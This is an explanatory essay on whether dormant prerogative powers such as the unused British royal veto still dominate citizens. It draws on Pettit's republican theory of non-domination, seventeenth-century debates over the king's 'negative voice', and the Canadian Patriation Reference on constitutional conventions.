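# Dormant prerogative powers: does discretion that is never used still dominate?

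## What a dormant power is and why it raises a question about freedom

A dormant power is a power that still exists in law but that its holder has not used for a long time. The best-known British example is the power to refuse royal assent, the monarch's formal agreement, which a bill needs to become law after passing both the House of Commons and the House of Lords. According to *Royal Assent*, an entry in UK Parliament's online glossary, the monarch has the right to refuse, last did so in 1708, and now gives assent as a formality. One unelected person can therefore still legally veto any bill that Parliament passes.

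Whether a dormant veto makes people less free depends partly on what kind of power the veto is and partly on what freedom is. The veto may leave everyone as free as if it did not exist, or people may be less than free because they depend on a ruler's forbearance, however long that forbearance lasts.

### Prerogative powers and the people who use them

The veto is a royal prerogative power, meaning one that the common law, built up through judges' decisions, leaves to the Crown without any Act of Parliament. Torrance (2023), in the House of Commons Library briefing *The royal prerogative and ministerial advice*, uses the constitutional theorist A. V. Dicey's classic definition of the prerogative as a "residue" of discretionary authority. English and Scottish monarchs once governed, legislated and judged by such powers, which Parliament has since cut back. Where a statute and the prerogative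 conflict, the statute prevails. Parliament can abolish a prerogative power, and the Crown cannot give itself a new one.

Nobody has a complete list of the prerogative powers that survive. The journalist Walter Bagehot wrote in 1867 of "a hundred such powers which waver between reality and desuetude", and expected a long legal argument if the Queen ever tried to use them. In 2007 and 2008 the British government asked 64 departments and agencies which prerogative powers they relied on, but did not claim that the resulting list was complete. A power can therefore go unused for so long that lawyers are no longer sure it still exists.

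Ministers control most of the powers that are still regularly used. They exercise some themselves, such as the power to recognise a foreign state. In other matters, such as pardons and most honours, ministers decide and the King acts on their advice, a recommendation that the monarch is generally expected to follow. Torrance cites the constitutional historian Vernon Bogdanor, who considers the word "advice" a euphemism because formal advice works as an instruction. The minister who gives it answers for it in Parliament. The monarch may argue before a minister gives formal advice. George V resisted receiving a Soviet ambassador in 1929, but gave way when the Foreign Secretary made clear that the whole Cabinet was advising it.

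A few powers remain closer to the monarch in person. They include the choice of a prime minister, some personal honours and, in exceptional circumstances, the dissolution of Parliament, which leads to a general election. The Cabinet Manual, the British government's guide to its own constitutional practice, applies the term "reserve powers" to some of them, such as dismissing a government. A reserve power is a power that a monarch or governor-general may, on some views, use without or against ministers' advice. (A governor-general represents the monarch in another country of which the monarch is head of state, such as Australia.)

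The definition needs "on some views" because scholars disagree about which powers qualify. One example is *prorogation*, the ending of a parliamentary session. *Unconstitutional Prorogation of Parliament* argues that the monarch may refuse advice to prorogue in exceptional circumstances, such as when the government has lost the confidence of the Commons. Torrance knows of no modern British monarch who has refused, and considers it unclear how far such advice is binding.

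The powers have also lain idle for very different lengths of time, as the dates that Torrance gives for the United Kingdom show.

| Power | Last use by a British monarch |
|---|---|
| Refusing assent to a bill | 1708 |
| Dismissing a prime minister | 1834, by William IV |
| Dissolving Parliament unilaterally | 1835 |
| Refusing a prime minister's request to dissolve Parliament | November 1910, apparently, before George V changed his mind |
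| Choosing a prime minister by personal discretion | 1963, by Elizabeth II, after broad consultation in the Conservative Party |

The length of time a power has gone unused is alone a poor guide to whether it has lapsed. In 1975, Australia's governor-general dismissed a prime minister, although the power to do so had gone unused in Britain for well over a century.

### Royal assent and the convention behind it

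Royal assent is the last step in making an Act. Once both Houses have passed a bill, the Lord Chancellor, a government minister, sends the monarch a commission, a document listing the bills that are ready, and asks in a written submission for the monarch's signature "if you shall so please". The monarch signs, and each House is then told that assent has been given. Under the procedure in the House of Lords' *Companion to the Standing Orders* (2007), the bill becomes an Act when the second House has been told. This happens many times a year and takes moments. Westminster Brief's *Royal Assent* (2026) records that on 8 July 2026 the Commons heard that the King had assented to the National Security (State Threats) Act and to a church measure on clergy conduct, then moved on to a bill about public procurement.

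The clerks mark each public Act with a phrase in Norman French, *Le Roy le veult*, "the King wills it". They have another phrase for a refusal, *Le Roy s'avisera*, which The National Archives' *Original Acts of Parliament and Royal Assent* translates as "The King will take advice". Official lists of prerogative powers also include the veto. A UK parliamentary committee report repeats one such list by the Office of the Parliamentary Counsel, the lawyers who draft government bills. The list includes the power "to give or refuse Royal Assent".

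In law, then, the monarch has discretion, the freedom to decide by one's own judgement whether to use a power. In practice the monarch is bound by a convention, a rule of political conduct that office-holders treat as binding but courts do not enforce. A court can hold a government to the Bill of Rights of 1689, which made it illegal for the Crown to levy taxes by prerogative without Parliament's grant. But if a monarch broke convention by refusing assent, a judge could not order them to sign.

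The penalty for rejecting a government's formal advice would be political, and its size is uncertain. Bogdanor expects that the government would normally resign, which would put the monarch at odds with a major party and risk permanently ending the throne's neutrality. Torrance contrasts this view with that of the constitutional lawyer Anne Twomey, who doubts that many governments would give up office over such a quarrel. Lawyers have tests for whether a convention exists, but a convention that passes them is still not a law.

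### Domination and the kind master

The philosophical part of the problem starts with a slave who has a kind master. He lets her work, travel and spend her time as she chooses. He has never stopped her from doing anything and has no wish to. She still needs his permission for all of it, because he could withdraw it tomorrow without having to give anyone a reason.

Her condition is domination, which means being subject to another's unchecked power to interfere in one's choices, whether or not the other person uses it. The philosopher Philip Pettit has done most to revive the idea in political theory. In *Domination and Subordination*, Pettit (2026) traces the word to the Roman *dominatio*, the relationship that made a slave dependent on a master. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on domination describes the core idea as a kind of power, usually over other people, that involves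 an imbalance between the parties, with master and slave as the most obvious case.

Whether the slave is free depends on how freedom is defined. A person choosing among several options has freedom as non-interference if she could take whichever option she decided on, and no one else has removed or penalised an option or is likely to do so. The slave is free in this sense if her master's kindness is reliable. A person has freedom as non-domination to the extent that she controls any power others have to interfere in the choice. The slave is unfree in this sense because she has no control over her master's power.

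Philosophers who prefer the non-domination definition call themselves republicans, after a tradition of thought about liberty that goes back to Rome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on republicanism associates the tradition today with Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner. The name does not simply mean opposition to monarchy, although republicans of this sort have an obvious reason to examine a royal veto closely.

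People have long applied the argument outside the household. In the 1760s the British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax on its American colonies, but declared in an associated Act that it had the right to impose such taxes whenever it wished. An interview in the magazine Persuasion describes Parliament's message as that of a "kindly boss" telling the colonists that they no longer had to pay, but that this was a favour.

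A monarch with an unused veto resembles the master, who also holds a power he doesn't use, but the two powers differ in their scope and in why they go unused. The master can interfere in any part of the slave's life, whereas a royal veto applies to one step in law-making, and its only direct effect is to leave the old law in place. Using it would interfere with a collective choice that voters make through their representatives. The master holds back out of good nature, while the monarch follows a practice that ministers, members of Parliament and palace officials all expect to continue. Much of the disagreement is about whether such an expectation checks a power or merely describes how its holder usually behaves.

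### Why a power goes unused

Three centuries without a veto could have come about in quite different ways, and they do not support the same conclusion.

A power may go unused because no occasion for it arose. If the monarch was content to sign every bill presented, we can't tell from the record whether the monarch would have signed an unwelcome one, or whether anyone could have resisted a refusal. The power may even prevent the situations that would call for its use. Lord Armstrong, a former head of the British civil service, told a House of Lords committee that the "very existence" of the power to dismiss a prime minister should ensure that nobody ever needs to use it. If he is right, prime ministers behave differently because the power exists, and its long disuse is a sign of its strength.

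A power may also go unused because its holder had occasion to use it and refrained. According to Torrance, George V agreed to dissolve Parliament in 1918, 1923 and 1924, each time extremely reluctantly. He had a reason to refuse but did not, which is better evidence of restraint than a period in which he had no reason to refuse. It does not show whether he felt bound to agree or only thought refusal unwise.

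A power may also go unused because somebody prevents its holder from acting. In 2022 there was speculation that Boris Johnson, then prime minister, might try to avoid resigning by asking Elizabeth II to dissolve Parliament. Several writers have since described a plan among senior officials to keep the request from reaching her, if necessary by telling Downing Street that she "couldn't come to the phone". If the officials had carried out the plan, the absence of an election would have been evidence that other people could hold Johnson back, but not that he had restrained himself.

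Some real cases are hard to classify. In 1918 George V tried to persuade the prime minister, David Lloyd George, to keep the head of the army in his post, but backed down when Lloyd George threatened to resign. This could be described as the king choosing to give way or as the prime minister stopping him. The description matters because only prevention is direct evidence of an external constraint, meaning a limit that would still hold if the power's holder changed their mind.

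### Existence, effect and remedy

"Does an unused power dominate?" therefore runs together three questions that can have different answers.

The kind master's power in a slave society plainly exists in law, but whether a dormant prerogative does may be a matter of opinion. Writing about assent, Twomey concludes only that an underlying discretion "may continue to exist", constrained by convention.

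*Could the holder make its use effective?* A legal power is worth little if others won't cooperate when its holder uses it, and some powers need more cooperation than others. To refuse assent, the monarch need only leave a document unsigned, because a bill can't become law without assent. Dismissing a government requires much more help, because the monarch has to find another government that can run the country and get its business through the Commons.

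Other institutions can sometimes stop or undo a monarch's or minister's use of such a power. In 1990 King Baudouin of Belgium refused to sign a law that liberalised abortion. His ministers declared him unable to reign and signed it themselves, so the law took effect despite his refusal, and Parliament restored him the next day. British courts can also sometimes undo a use of the prerogative. In 2019 the Supreme Court found that Boris Johnson's advice to prorogue Parliament was unlawful and treated the prorogation as void. Abolishing the royal veto by statute is harder to rely on in an emergency, because under the ordinary procedure the bill to abolish it would itself need royal assent.

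A master's power over a slave is a clear case of domination because the answers to the three questions are yes, yes and no. For a dormant prerogative, the answers may be yes, a doubtful yes and perhaps, and theories differ over which answer determines whether the power dominates.

The same questions apply to an AI holder, which can be a person, company or government that controls very capable AI, or an AI system that itself holds power over people.

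On the republican view, an unchecked power dominates the people under it even if its holder never uses it. A constitutional reply is that a convention of non-use can become so settled that it limits the holder in practice, even if the holder still has discretion in law. Some critics of republicanism hold instead that freedom depends on how likely the holder is to interfere. Some people would keep dormant powers as a safeguard against a government that attacks the constitution, while others would have Parliament abolish them.

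## The view that a power dominates even if it is never used

Republicans hold that people who live under someone else's unchecked power do as they like only by permission, even if they always get it. Pettit gives the example of an employer who can fire a worker for speaking out about the government. She says what she thinks at election time and keeps her job, but only because her employer is willing to let her. Pettit concludes that she has latitude but not liberty.

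### Pettit's formula

In his 2012 book *On the People's Terms*, Pettit says that B dominates A to the extent that B has a power to interfere in A's choice and A does not control that power.

B can be a person or an organised body such as a company or a state. In Pettit's sense of the word, B interferes by removing one of A's options, replacing it with a different one (for example, by attaching a penalty), misrepresenting it to A, or credibly threatening to do any of these. A controls B's power if B can use it only on terms that A imposes. Suppose a man gives a friend his car keys before a party and tells her to return them in the morning. She can now stop him from driving, but she doesn't dominate him, because he set the terms.

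The test of control replaced an earlier one. In *Republicanism* (1997), Pettit defined domination as a capacity for "arbitrary" interference, meaning interference that fails to track people's shared interests as they themselves judge them. In a review of the book, Kelly (1999) doubted that this required democracy, since a government that consulted everyone and answered their objections might track their interests well without giving them a vote. Under the 2012 formula, such a government still dominates, because people who are only consulted do not set the terms on which they are ruled. So does a monarch who studies every bill carefully and would refuse only the bad ones.

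The formula also separates republican accounts of freedom from older ones. Thomas Hobbes thought a person unfree only if something stopped her from doing what she wanted to do. Isaiah Berlin objected that a prisoner could then free himself by learning to like prison. Berlin compared a free choice to a set of doors that must all be open, including those the person has no wish to go through. In *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, Pettit (2024) adds a doorkeeper who can shut any of the doors at his discretion. If he never does, then on Berlin's theory the person loses no freedom. Pettit replies that the doorkeeper still has "standby control", since anyone who walks through does so with his permission. A monarch who signs every bill but could refuse is in the same position. Berlin had argued that a person's freedom should not depend on what she happens to want, and Pettit adds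 that it should not depend on what other people happen to want either.

### A power that exists and a power that might arise

The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects to republicans that if the mere possibility of interference were enough for domination, everyone would be dominated all the time, because any group of strangers could in principle band together against anybody. Pettit answers by separating two kinds of possibility. An agent dominates you only if it is possible *for* that agent, as things stand, to interfere in your choices should it decide to. If it is merely possible *that* such an agent will one day appear, or that an existing agent will gain the means to interfere, you face a risk of domination.

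The royal veto shows the difference between a power that someone holds and one that someone could be given. The King can currently refuse a bill. If Parliament abolished the veto, a later Parliament might restore it, but until then nobody would hold it.

Pettit thinks the chance of interference is a reason for concern both when someone already has power over you and when someone might acquire it, and that this concern should be proportional to the chance. When someone already has the power, he sees a second reason for concern, which is that you are subject to it. This reason does not weaken as the power becomes less likely to be used. Suppose one constitution gives the monarch a veto and another has abolished it, and that a royal refusal next year under the first is exactly as unlikely as the veto being restored and used under the second. Anyone who cares only about the likelihood of interference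 should be indifferent between the two constitutions. Pettit would not be, because under the first people are already subject to the monarch's power. Readers who see no difference between the two disagree with the republican view on this point.

Pettit's main defence is that a power is a fact about the actual world. Someone who worries about her employer's right to fire her is worrying about a power the employer has now, not about an imaginary world in which the employer is nasty. That seems right, and Pettit points out that Kolodny himself takes power over a person to include what its holder *can* do. But showing that the power is real doesn't yet show that it harms anyone if nobody will use it. For that, Pettit relies on cases such as the kind master and on an argument about character.

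A king might treat his subjects well only because he wants historians to praise him, and his subjects would have reason to fear the day he stopped caring. In *The Control Theory of Legitimacy*, Pettit asks whether they would be free under a king whose goodness did not depend on such a chance motive. He thinks they would be safer but still unfree, because even a virtuous king can lose his virtue or fail to live up to it on a particular day, and his subjects depend on his doing neither. The argument would not apply to a ruler who was incapable of acting badly, but Pettit calls the idea of such a human being fantastical. He quotes the seventeenth-century republican Algernon Sidney, who counted as a slave anyone who serves even "the best and gentlest man in the world".

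A dormant power can dominate people who do not know about it. Somebody who discovers years later that a neighbour could have ruined her at any time learns that she was less free than she had supposed, and Britons who have never heard of the royal veto are in the position she was in before she found out. The holder, however, must know about the power, because according to Pettit an agent who is unaware of having the means to interfere does not yet have a power of interference. Some of the old prerogatives that Bagehot thought half dead may have been forgotten by everyone, including the Crown's own lawyers, in which case they dominate nobody until somebody finds them again. The veto has never been forgotten, since each list of bills reaches the monarch with a request for a signature.

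Republicans agree less about how lasting the power must be. Gädeke (2019), in *Does a Mugger Dominate?*, argues that "capacity to interfere" is ambiguous. If a mugger's momentary chance to rob a passer-by is enough for domination, the concept is far too broad to describe social life, but if domination requires the actual robbery, the view becomes one about interference. Pettit accepts that a mugger dominates, if only briefly. This difficulty does not apply to the veto, because the veto belongs to an office and passes from one monarch to the next.

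### The king's "negative voice"

In the 1640s, English writers used this argument against the royal veto, which they called the king's "negative voice". Skinner traces their reasoning to Rome in his chapter of van Gelderen and Skinner's *Republicanism* (2002). The *Digest* of Roman law divided all people into the free and the slaves, and defined a slave as someone under another's power. Cicero told the Romans that the most miserable thing about slavery was that even a master who was not oppressive could become so if he wished. Educated Englishmen read such passages in Latin at university, and by 1608 Livy, Tacitus and Sallust were also available in English.

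The lawyer and pamphleteer Henry Parker first used the argument against a tax. Charles I had been raising "ship money" without Parliament's consent and had extended it to inland counties. Parker attacked the levy in *The Case of Shipmoney* in November 1640, as the Long Parliament opened. He objected less to the sums than to the claim that the king alone could judge how much to take and how often. In words that Skinner quotes, it was "enough" that the king's subjects and all they had were "at his discretion". If they could only "presume well of our Princes", Parker saw no difference between their condition and that of slaves.

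At that stage hardly anyone questioned the veto. As late as December 1641 John Pym, the unofficial leader of the opposition in the Commons, accepted it as beyond dispute. But a rebellion had broken out in Ireland that October, and in January 1642 Charles tried to arrest five members of Parliament. In February the two Houses sent him a Militia Ordinance that would have put the country's armed forces under people they approved. When Charles stalled, the Houses voted to treat his delay as a refusal, passed the ordinance on their own authority on 5 March, and ten days later declared it binding without his assent.

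The Houses at first defended this as an emergency measure. Cicero had written that the safety of the people must be the supreme law, and the Houses claimed that evil counsellors had so misled the king that he could not see the danger. This argument left the veto intact in ordinary times. Charles I made a strong reply on 18 June in *Propositions Made by Both Houses of Parliament* (1642). He argued that King, Lords and Commons made the laws jointly, each with a free vote, and that he had as much right to reject a proposal as the Houses had to make one. Without that right, he said, he would be no more than a "Duke of Venice". Skinner considers the king's legal case almost unanswerable.

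Parker replied within a fortnight in *Observations upon some of his Majesties late Answers and Expresses*. He begins by tracing royal power to the "grant, consent or trust" of men, where the king had traced it to God and the law. He then attacks the king's negative voice, or veto. He argues that if the king can defeat anything the Houses do "meerely by dissent", they depend on him, and Parliament is more servile than the lower courts. Since the Lords and Commons represent the whole kingdom, everybody else depends on him too. He concludes that the veto turns the English from a free people into a nation of slaves who hold their lives, liberties and laws at the king's "meer discretion". Parker thought the Venetians had good reason to keep their dukes weak, because they feared this same bondage.

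The episode is good evidence that the idea is old, but weaker evidence about an unused veto, because in 1642 Charles was withholding assent from a measure that the Houses badly wanted. Parker's earlier pamphlet is closer to the modern claim, since its grievance is that the discretion exists, whatever the king does with it. Skinner also warns against treating slavery as the main theme of the *Observations*, most of which defends Parliament's emergency powers. The Houses took up the stronger argument, about slavery, when the weaker one had run into trouble. Hobbes, who loathed it, complained that men who read too many Greek and Roman books had come to think that everyone living under a monarchy was a slave.

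A modern republican would notice a flaw in Parker's remedy. Liberty Fund's *Henry Parker on Parliament's role in limiting the power of Kings* takes from him the idea of Parliament as a guard against the guardians. But if the two Houses can make law alone whenever they judge it necessary, the unchecked power has moved from the king to them. Removing the king's veto does not by itself give ordinary people control over that power.

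### The Declaratory Act

The American dispute of the 1760s is a closer example of a power that its holder has set aside. When Parliament repealed the Stamp Act in 1766, it also passed the Declaratory Act, which asserted that Parliament had "of right" the "full power and authority to make laws and statutes" binding on the colonies.

Richard Price, an English supporter of the colonists' cause, wrote in a passage that Pettit quotes that people under the power of masters "cannot be denominated free, however equitably and kindly they may ...". He added that this was as true of communities as of individuals. His fellow radical Joseph Priestley predicted that the colonists would fall into "as complete servitude" as any people in history if Parliament went on taxing them. Price's remark is the better statement of the republican view of unused powers because, unlike Priestley's, it applies even if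 Parliament collects no taxes.

Opponents of American independence, including Jeremy Bentham, thought the colonists had no special grievance. They understood freedom as non-interference and, as Kelly reports their argument, the British government interfered with the colonists no more than with people in Britain. A republican can accept that comparison and still object that no colonist had any control over the House of Commons, while some people in Britain had a small share of control because they could vote for it.

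The colonists also had a more ordinary reason to be alarmed, because they could read the Declaratory Act as a warning of more taxes, and Parliament did tax them again in 1767. We therefore can't infer from their anger how people would feel about a power that its holder was never going to use.

Skinner titled his 2025 book on this tradition *Liberty as Independence*. Pettit agrees with him that the idea never belonged to republicans alone, but prefers the older word "independency" because "independence" suggests self-sufficiency. The tradition objects to dependence on another's will. A farmer depends on the weather and a shopkeeper on her customers, but neither is unfree for that reason.

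### Who a royal veto dominates

We can apply Pettit's formula to the unused veto by taking the monarch as B. The monarch can refuse a bill on any subject, and refusing it removes an option, which is the plainest kind of interference.

The choice to change the law or leave it alone belongs in the first place to Parliament, but the law lets the monarch refuse assent without giving reasons. If in practice the monarch would refuse only on ministers' advice, the ministers' will would decide. The government would then have power over Parliament, and voters would have some control over how it used that power, because they can remove a government.

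The remaining term is control. An American president also has a veto, but voters elect the president for four years, and two-thirds of each house of Congress can override a refusal. Nobody elects the British monarch, and Parliament cannot override a refusal. Ministers and members of Parliament could make a monarch regret refusing a bill, and defenders of convention think this prospect amounts to control. If only legal powers count, it does not, so the monarch dominates Parliament in its choice of laws.

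A natural objection is that this has little to do with anyone's freedom. The King can use his veto only to block Parliament, which is an institution. He cannot use it to stop a citizen from speaking, moving or changing her job.

Parker replied that Parliament is the people by representation, and Price replied that a community can be unfree just as a person can. Neither reply fully answers the objection. Parker's depends on how well Parliament represents the people, and most of the English had no vote in 1642. Pettit is willing to assume that the domination of a group matters only because of what it does to the individuals in it, so a republican who follows him has to trace the veto's effect on individual citizens.

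One way the monarch's power to refuse a bill can subject people to the monarch's will is through the laws that protect them from each other. Imagine that Parliament passes a bill forbidding employers to sack workers for their political opinions. The worker at the start of this section can speak without her employer's permission only if the monarch signs it. If the monarch refuses, it is strictly still her employer who dominates her, since the refusal only leaves his power as it was. But whether she escapes his domination depends on the monarch's will.

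The more direct argument starts from the state's own power. Every law interferes with the people who must obey it, and on Pettit's view the state dominates them unless they share control over what it does. He distinguishes the state's power to keep people inside a territory, its power to treat individuals or groups unequally, and its discretionary power to choose the general laws everyone lives under. The veto is part of that discretionary power, and the citizens do not control the person who holds it.

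Pettit uses what he calls the tough-luck test to judge whether citizens control the state well enough. People who lose a political fight should have good reason to think that they were just unlucky, and that the decision did not depend on an ill or indifferent will in authority. A woman whose bill is voted down in the Commons can think this if the voting system is fair. She can't if both Houses pass the bill and the monarch refuses it, because one person's will decided the outcome. Her neighbour who opposed the bill would be delighted, but would owe the result to royal favour. Both are subject to the veto even before the monarch uses it, because each new Act becomes law only with the monarch's permission.

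This answers the objection, though it leaves a much smaller complaint than Parker's. Parker likened the king's claim to the power of the "Grand Seignior", the Ottoman sultan. A veto alone gives far less power than that, and the monarch can use it to harm a particular group only by blocking a bill that would have helped it. Pettit applies a different test, the eyeball test, to relations between citizens. Free people can look each other in the eye without good reason to fear or defer to one another because of a power to interfere. It is hard to believe that anyone in Britain has reason to avoid the King's eye because he might refuse a bill. So the unused veto seems to fail the test for a people's control over its laws, but it does not seem to make any individual unfree in the way a slave is.

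### Whether long disuse reduces domination

The formula's words "to the extent that" allow domination to come in degrees. In his 2024 chapter, Pettit says that one agent dominates another in a choice just to the extent that it can interfere on a relatively discretionary basis, meaning "with little or no difficulty or danger". He lists five ways this ability may vary, and each has a counterpart in the royal veto.

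| What may vary | The unused royal veto |
|---|---|
| How congenial the holder finds interfering | A monarch brought up to sign every bill may find refusal repugnant |
| Whether the ability is a passing opportunity or a lasting one | Lasting, because it belongs to the office |
| Whether the holder ever uses it | No use since 1708 |
| Whether the holder would remove, penalise or misrepresent an option | Removal of the option to change the law |
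| How much difficulty or danger the holder faces | Very little in withholding a signature, perhaps a great deal afterwards |

The list does not include how long ago the power was last used. It includes use only as something that may be present or absent while the domination remains. So if nothing else has changed, a monarch who last refused a bill three centuries ago dominates as much as one who refused a bill last week. Republicans who take the example of the kind master seriously should accept this, because the slave does not become a little freer with each year that her master leaves her alone.

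The consequences of refusing assent may well have changed, however. Just after 1708, a refusal would have had a recent precedent. Today it would astonish people, and a monarch who tried it might lose the throne. Pettit says that judges and other officials do not act at will when acting otherwise would endanger their own position. The same reasoning applies to a monarch who would be ruined by refusing. Pettit also allows that social norms can sometimes restrain the powerful where no law does. Long disuse can therefore reduce domination indirectly, by making people so used to assent that they would punish a refusal. How far it has done so depends on how people would respond to a refusal, which we cannot learn from three hundred years of assent.

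The entry about congeniality is harder to fit with the rest of the theory. If a monarch's distaste for refusing bills weakens the ability to refuse them, a master's distaste for cruelty must weaken his power over his slave. Pettit could say that the distaste lowers the degree of domination without ending it. But how congenial someone finds an act strongly affects how likely they are to do it, and the concern about power was supposed to apply however unlikely its use became. It seems more consistent to give the holder's feelings little or no weight and count only the difficulty and danger that other people would create.

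On that reading, a monarch who would certainly be deposed for vetoing a bill dominates less than one who would only get bad press, even if both have signed every bill put before them, but neither has lost the power altogether. An Act of Parliament abolishing the veto would remove it, though a later Parliament might bring it back.

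## The view that a settled convention turns discretion into constraint

Defenders of convention think other people's expectations already provide most of the constraint that republicans want from an Act of Parliament. They accept that the monarch has discretion in law but deny that it amounts to much in practice, because a settled rule forbids its use and the people around the monarch would uphold that rule if the monarch tried to break it.

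In 1867 Bagehot wrote that the Crown "has lost its veto", and that Queen Victoria "must sign her own death-warrant" if the Lords and Commons were unanimous in presenting it. Parliamentum's *No Discretion* (2011), an essay by the Canadian writer J. W. J. Bowden, quotes both remarks in arguing that the power to refuse assent no longer exists. Bagehot's "must" is ambiguous. It may mean that the Queen could not get away with refusing, or only that she would be wrong to refuse, in which case her subjects would still depend on her conscience.

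### Jennings's three questions

The constitutional lawyer Ivor Jennings proposed a test for telling a convention from a mere practice, which Russell (2011) quotes in full in *The Patriation and Quebec Veto References*. Jennings asks what the precedents are, whether the actors in them believed that a rule bound them, and whether there is a reason for the rule. One precedent with a good reason may be enough to establish a convention, but a long string of precedents without a reason does not establish one unless it is certain that the people concerned thought themselves bound.

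No British monarch has refused assent to a bill since 1708. This is evidence that convention constrains the monarch only to the extent that monarchs wanted to refuse some of those bills.

Monarchs' beliefs are harder to establish. The constitutional lawyer Peter Hogg, whom Bowden quotes, had no doubt that the convention existed but knew of no king, queen or governor who had ever explicitly acknowledged it. He called it "well understood although tacit". Ministers have been more explicit. In November 1882 the Canadian government recorded in a formal order that the Crown's veto was "obsolete and practically non-existent". The government added that ministers who could not accept a bill Parliament had passed should resign, because they could not advise the Crown to reject it.

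Bowden answers Hogg by citing a page on the monarchy's website, which in 2011 described the sovereign as "required to assent to all Bills passed by Parliament". The page is weak evidence of what monarchs have believed over three centuries, but it is at least a public commitment that a monarch who refused a bill would have to explain away.

The rule exists to protect responsible government, in which ministers govern only while the elected house supports them and answer to it for what the Crown does. If a monarch vetoed a bill on her own judgement, nobody would answer to the voters for that decision. The Canadian constitutional scholar Eugene Forsey argues in *The Courts and The Conventions of The Constitution* that a governor general who could do this would end responsible government.

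The rule therefore passes, though the evidence about belief is thinner than the rest. It is firmer when a monarch simply dislikes a bill than when ministers advise refusal, a case British lawyers argued about in 2019. Bowden thinks ministers may advise only on *when* assent is given. If they could advise a veto, a government could use the Crown to defeat the Commons, and the Commons could respond only by withdrawing its confidence, which would not bring the bill back.

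In December 2011, the Canadian Liberal leader Bob Rae asked the governor general to consider withholding assent from a bill on the Canadian Wheat Board until the courts had settled a dispute about it. Pat Martin, a New Democrat, had already suggested in the Commons that the governor general might refuse assent. Days later, Martin told Bowden that his party's research showed this was "not an option". His answer is useful evidence because he had wanted the governor general to refuse.

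### Who can end the restraint

Someone who never uses a power may be following a convention, but they may also be acting out of habit, keeping a promise or choosing not to use it. These reasons differ in who has to change their behaviour before the restraint ends.

| Why the monarch signs every bill | Who can end the restraint |
|---|---|
| Habit: signing is what the monarch has always done | The monarch, by doing something else |
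| Revocable policy: the monarch has decided to sign everything | The monarch, by deciding otherwise |
| Promise: the monarch has assured ministers that no refusal will come | The ministers, by releasing the monarch, who can break the promise but cannot cancel it |
| Convention: everyone concerned treats signing as a duty | The people who keep up the convention, by coming to accept refusals |
| Law: a statute removes the power to refuse | Parliament, by passing another Act |

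A monarch restrained only by habit or policy can drop the restraint whenever she likes. A promise gives ministers grounds for complaint if she breaks it, but no way to stop her. She cannot change a convention just by changing her mind, because other people would still treat a refusal as a breach.

Forsey's examples show how conventions change. Until 1868, a British government that lost a general election stayed in office until the new House of Commons voted it out. Benjamin Disraeli broke with this practice when the Liberals won a clear majority, because waiting for the vote would have wasted time. William Gladstone did the same, a little reluctantly, in 1874. The older practice had made sense when members owed their seats to their personal standing and moved from side to side, so that nobody could predict how the House would vote. Once electors voted for parties, the election result made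 the vote predictable. In 1885 the Irish Nationalists held the balance and nobody knew which side they would support, so the Conservative prime minister, Lord Salisbury, went back to waiting for the House to vote.

Disraeli could start the change by himself, but it became a new convention only because his opponents copied him. Similarly, if a monarch refused assent to a bill tomorrow, other people's reactions would decide whether she had broken the rule or set the first precedent for a different one.

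Those people do not always pay attention. In Canada, the Cabinet used to advise the governor general to dissolve Parliament, but since 1957 the prime minister has done so alone. Forsey traces this shift to a misreading of a Cabinet order first made in 1896, and he seems to have been almost the only person who objected. A convention has no text that anyone must amend, so it can change without a deliberate decision.

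The reason for a convention can also disappear. The constitutional scholar Edward McWhinney suggested in 1982 that the rule against refusing assent might no longer apply to Canada's governor general. He argued that the rule had developed to restrain hereditary monarchs and governors sent from Britain, whereas the modern governor general was a Canadian effectively chosen by the Canadian government for a limited term, and so could reasonably act as a check on Parliament. Forsey found this baffling. The rule exists so that elected ministers govern, and a Canadian's veto would frustrate that as much as an Englishman's. Forsey's argument is stronger, but a governor general who preferred McWhinney's could have cited his book as a respectable authority.

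### Why office-holders obey

Dicey, who gave lawyers the distinction between laws and conventions, thought that anyone who broke a convention would soon have to break the law as well. If ministers in his day had failed to summon Parliament for more than a year, the annual Act authorising army discipline would have lapsed, along with the authority for some taxes and spending. Officers and officials could then have carried on only by acting illegally, and the courts would have dealt with them, although no court would have enforced the convention itself.

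This explanation does not fit royal assent. A monarch who refuses a bill breaks no law, and usually nobody else has to break one afterwards, because the old law continues. The exception is a bill that grants supply, the money a government needs to operate. Without supply, officials could not lawfully pay the government's debts. But ministers would feel that pressure before the monarch did, so the threat of illegality would strengthen her position against them.

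The constraints on a monarch must therefore be mainly political. The law report *Resolution to amend the Constitution* quotes Canadian judges who said in 1981 that someone who disregards a convention may suffer political defeat or loss of office, and that the sanctions rest with other institutions of government, with public opinion and finally with the electorate. These sanctions fit ministers better than monarchs. Voters can vote out a government, and a Canadian prime minister can ask the monarch to dismiss a governor general, but the King faces no election and has no superior who could dismiss him. His ministers could still resign, and Parliament could press him to abdicate.

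### The Patriation Reference

The judges examined conventions more thoroughly than any court in the British tradition had before. In 1980 Canada still needed the British Parliament to amend its constitution. The prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, wanted to "patriate" it, or bring it under Canadian control, and to add a charter of rights. Talks with the provincial premiers failed that September, and on 2 October he announced that the federal government would send its request to London without them.

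Eight of the ten provinces objected. The Canadian Encyclopedia's *Patriation Reference* reports that in the provincial courts, Manitoba's judges sided with Trudeau 3–2 and Quebec's 4–1, while all three of Newfoundland's ruled against him. The Supreme Court heard the appeals together and ruled on 28 September 1981.

By seven votes to two it held that the law did not require the provinces' agreement. By six votes to three it held that convention did, without fixing how many provinces had to agree. The votes in the Supreme Court of Canada's *Constitutional Amendment References 1981 (Manitoba, Newfoundland and Quebec)* (1981) show that only four of the nine judges belonged to both majorities. Two thought the provinces' agreement necessary in law as well, and three denied that there was any such convention. The famous result, that Trudeau's plan was lawful but unconstitutional, was thus the complete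 opinion of four people. ("Unconstitutional" in Canada can mean contrary to the law of the constitution or, as here, contrary to its conventions.)

The six judges in the majority on convention used Jennings's three questions. In Russell's account, they found that the country's federal character provided a reason for the rule and that precedents showed earlier governments had sought provincial consent to changes of this kind.

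The Court also rejected the idea that a convention can harden, or "crystallize", into law over time. If the Court is right, the British veto still exists after three centuries of disuse, and only legislation could abolish it.

The judges used royal assent as an illustration. According to Forsey, they said that by convention neither the Queen nor her representatives in Canada could refuse assent to a bill on their own initiative, for instance because they disapproved of its policy. The Centre for Constitutional Studies (2019) likewise says that the governor general may legally refuse assent but would act unconstitutionally by doing so. If assent were refused anyway, the judges said, the courts would have to enforce the law rather than the convention, and so would not recognise the vetoed bill as valid.

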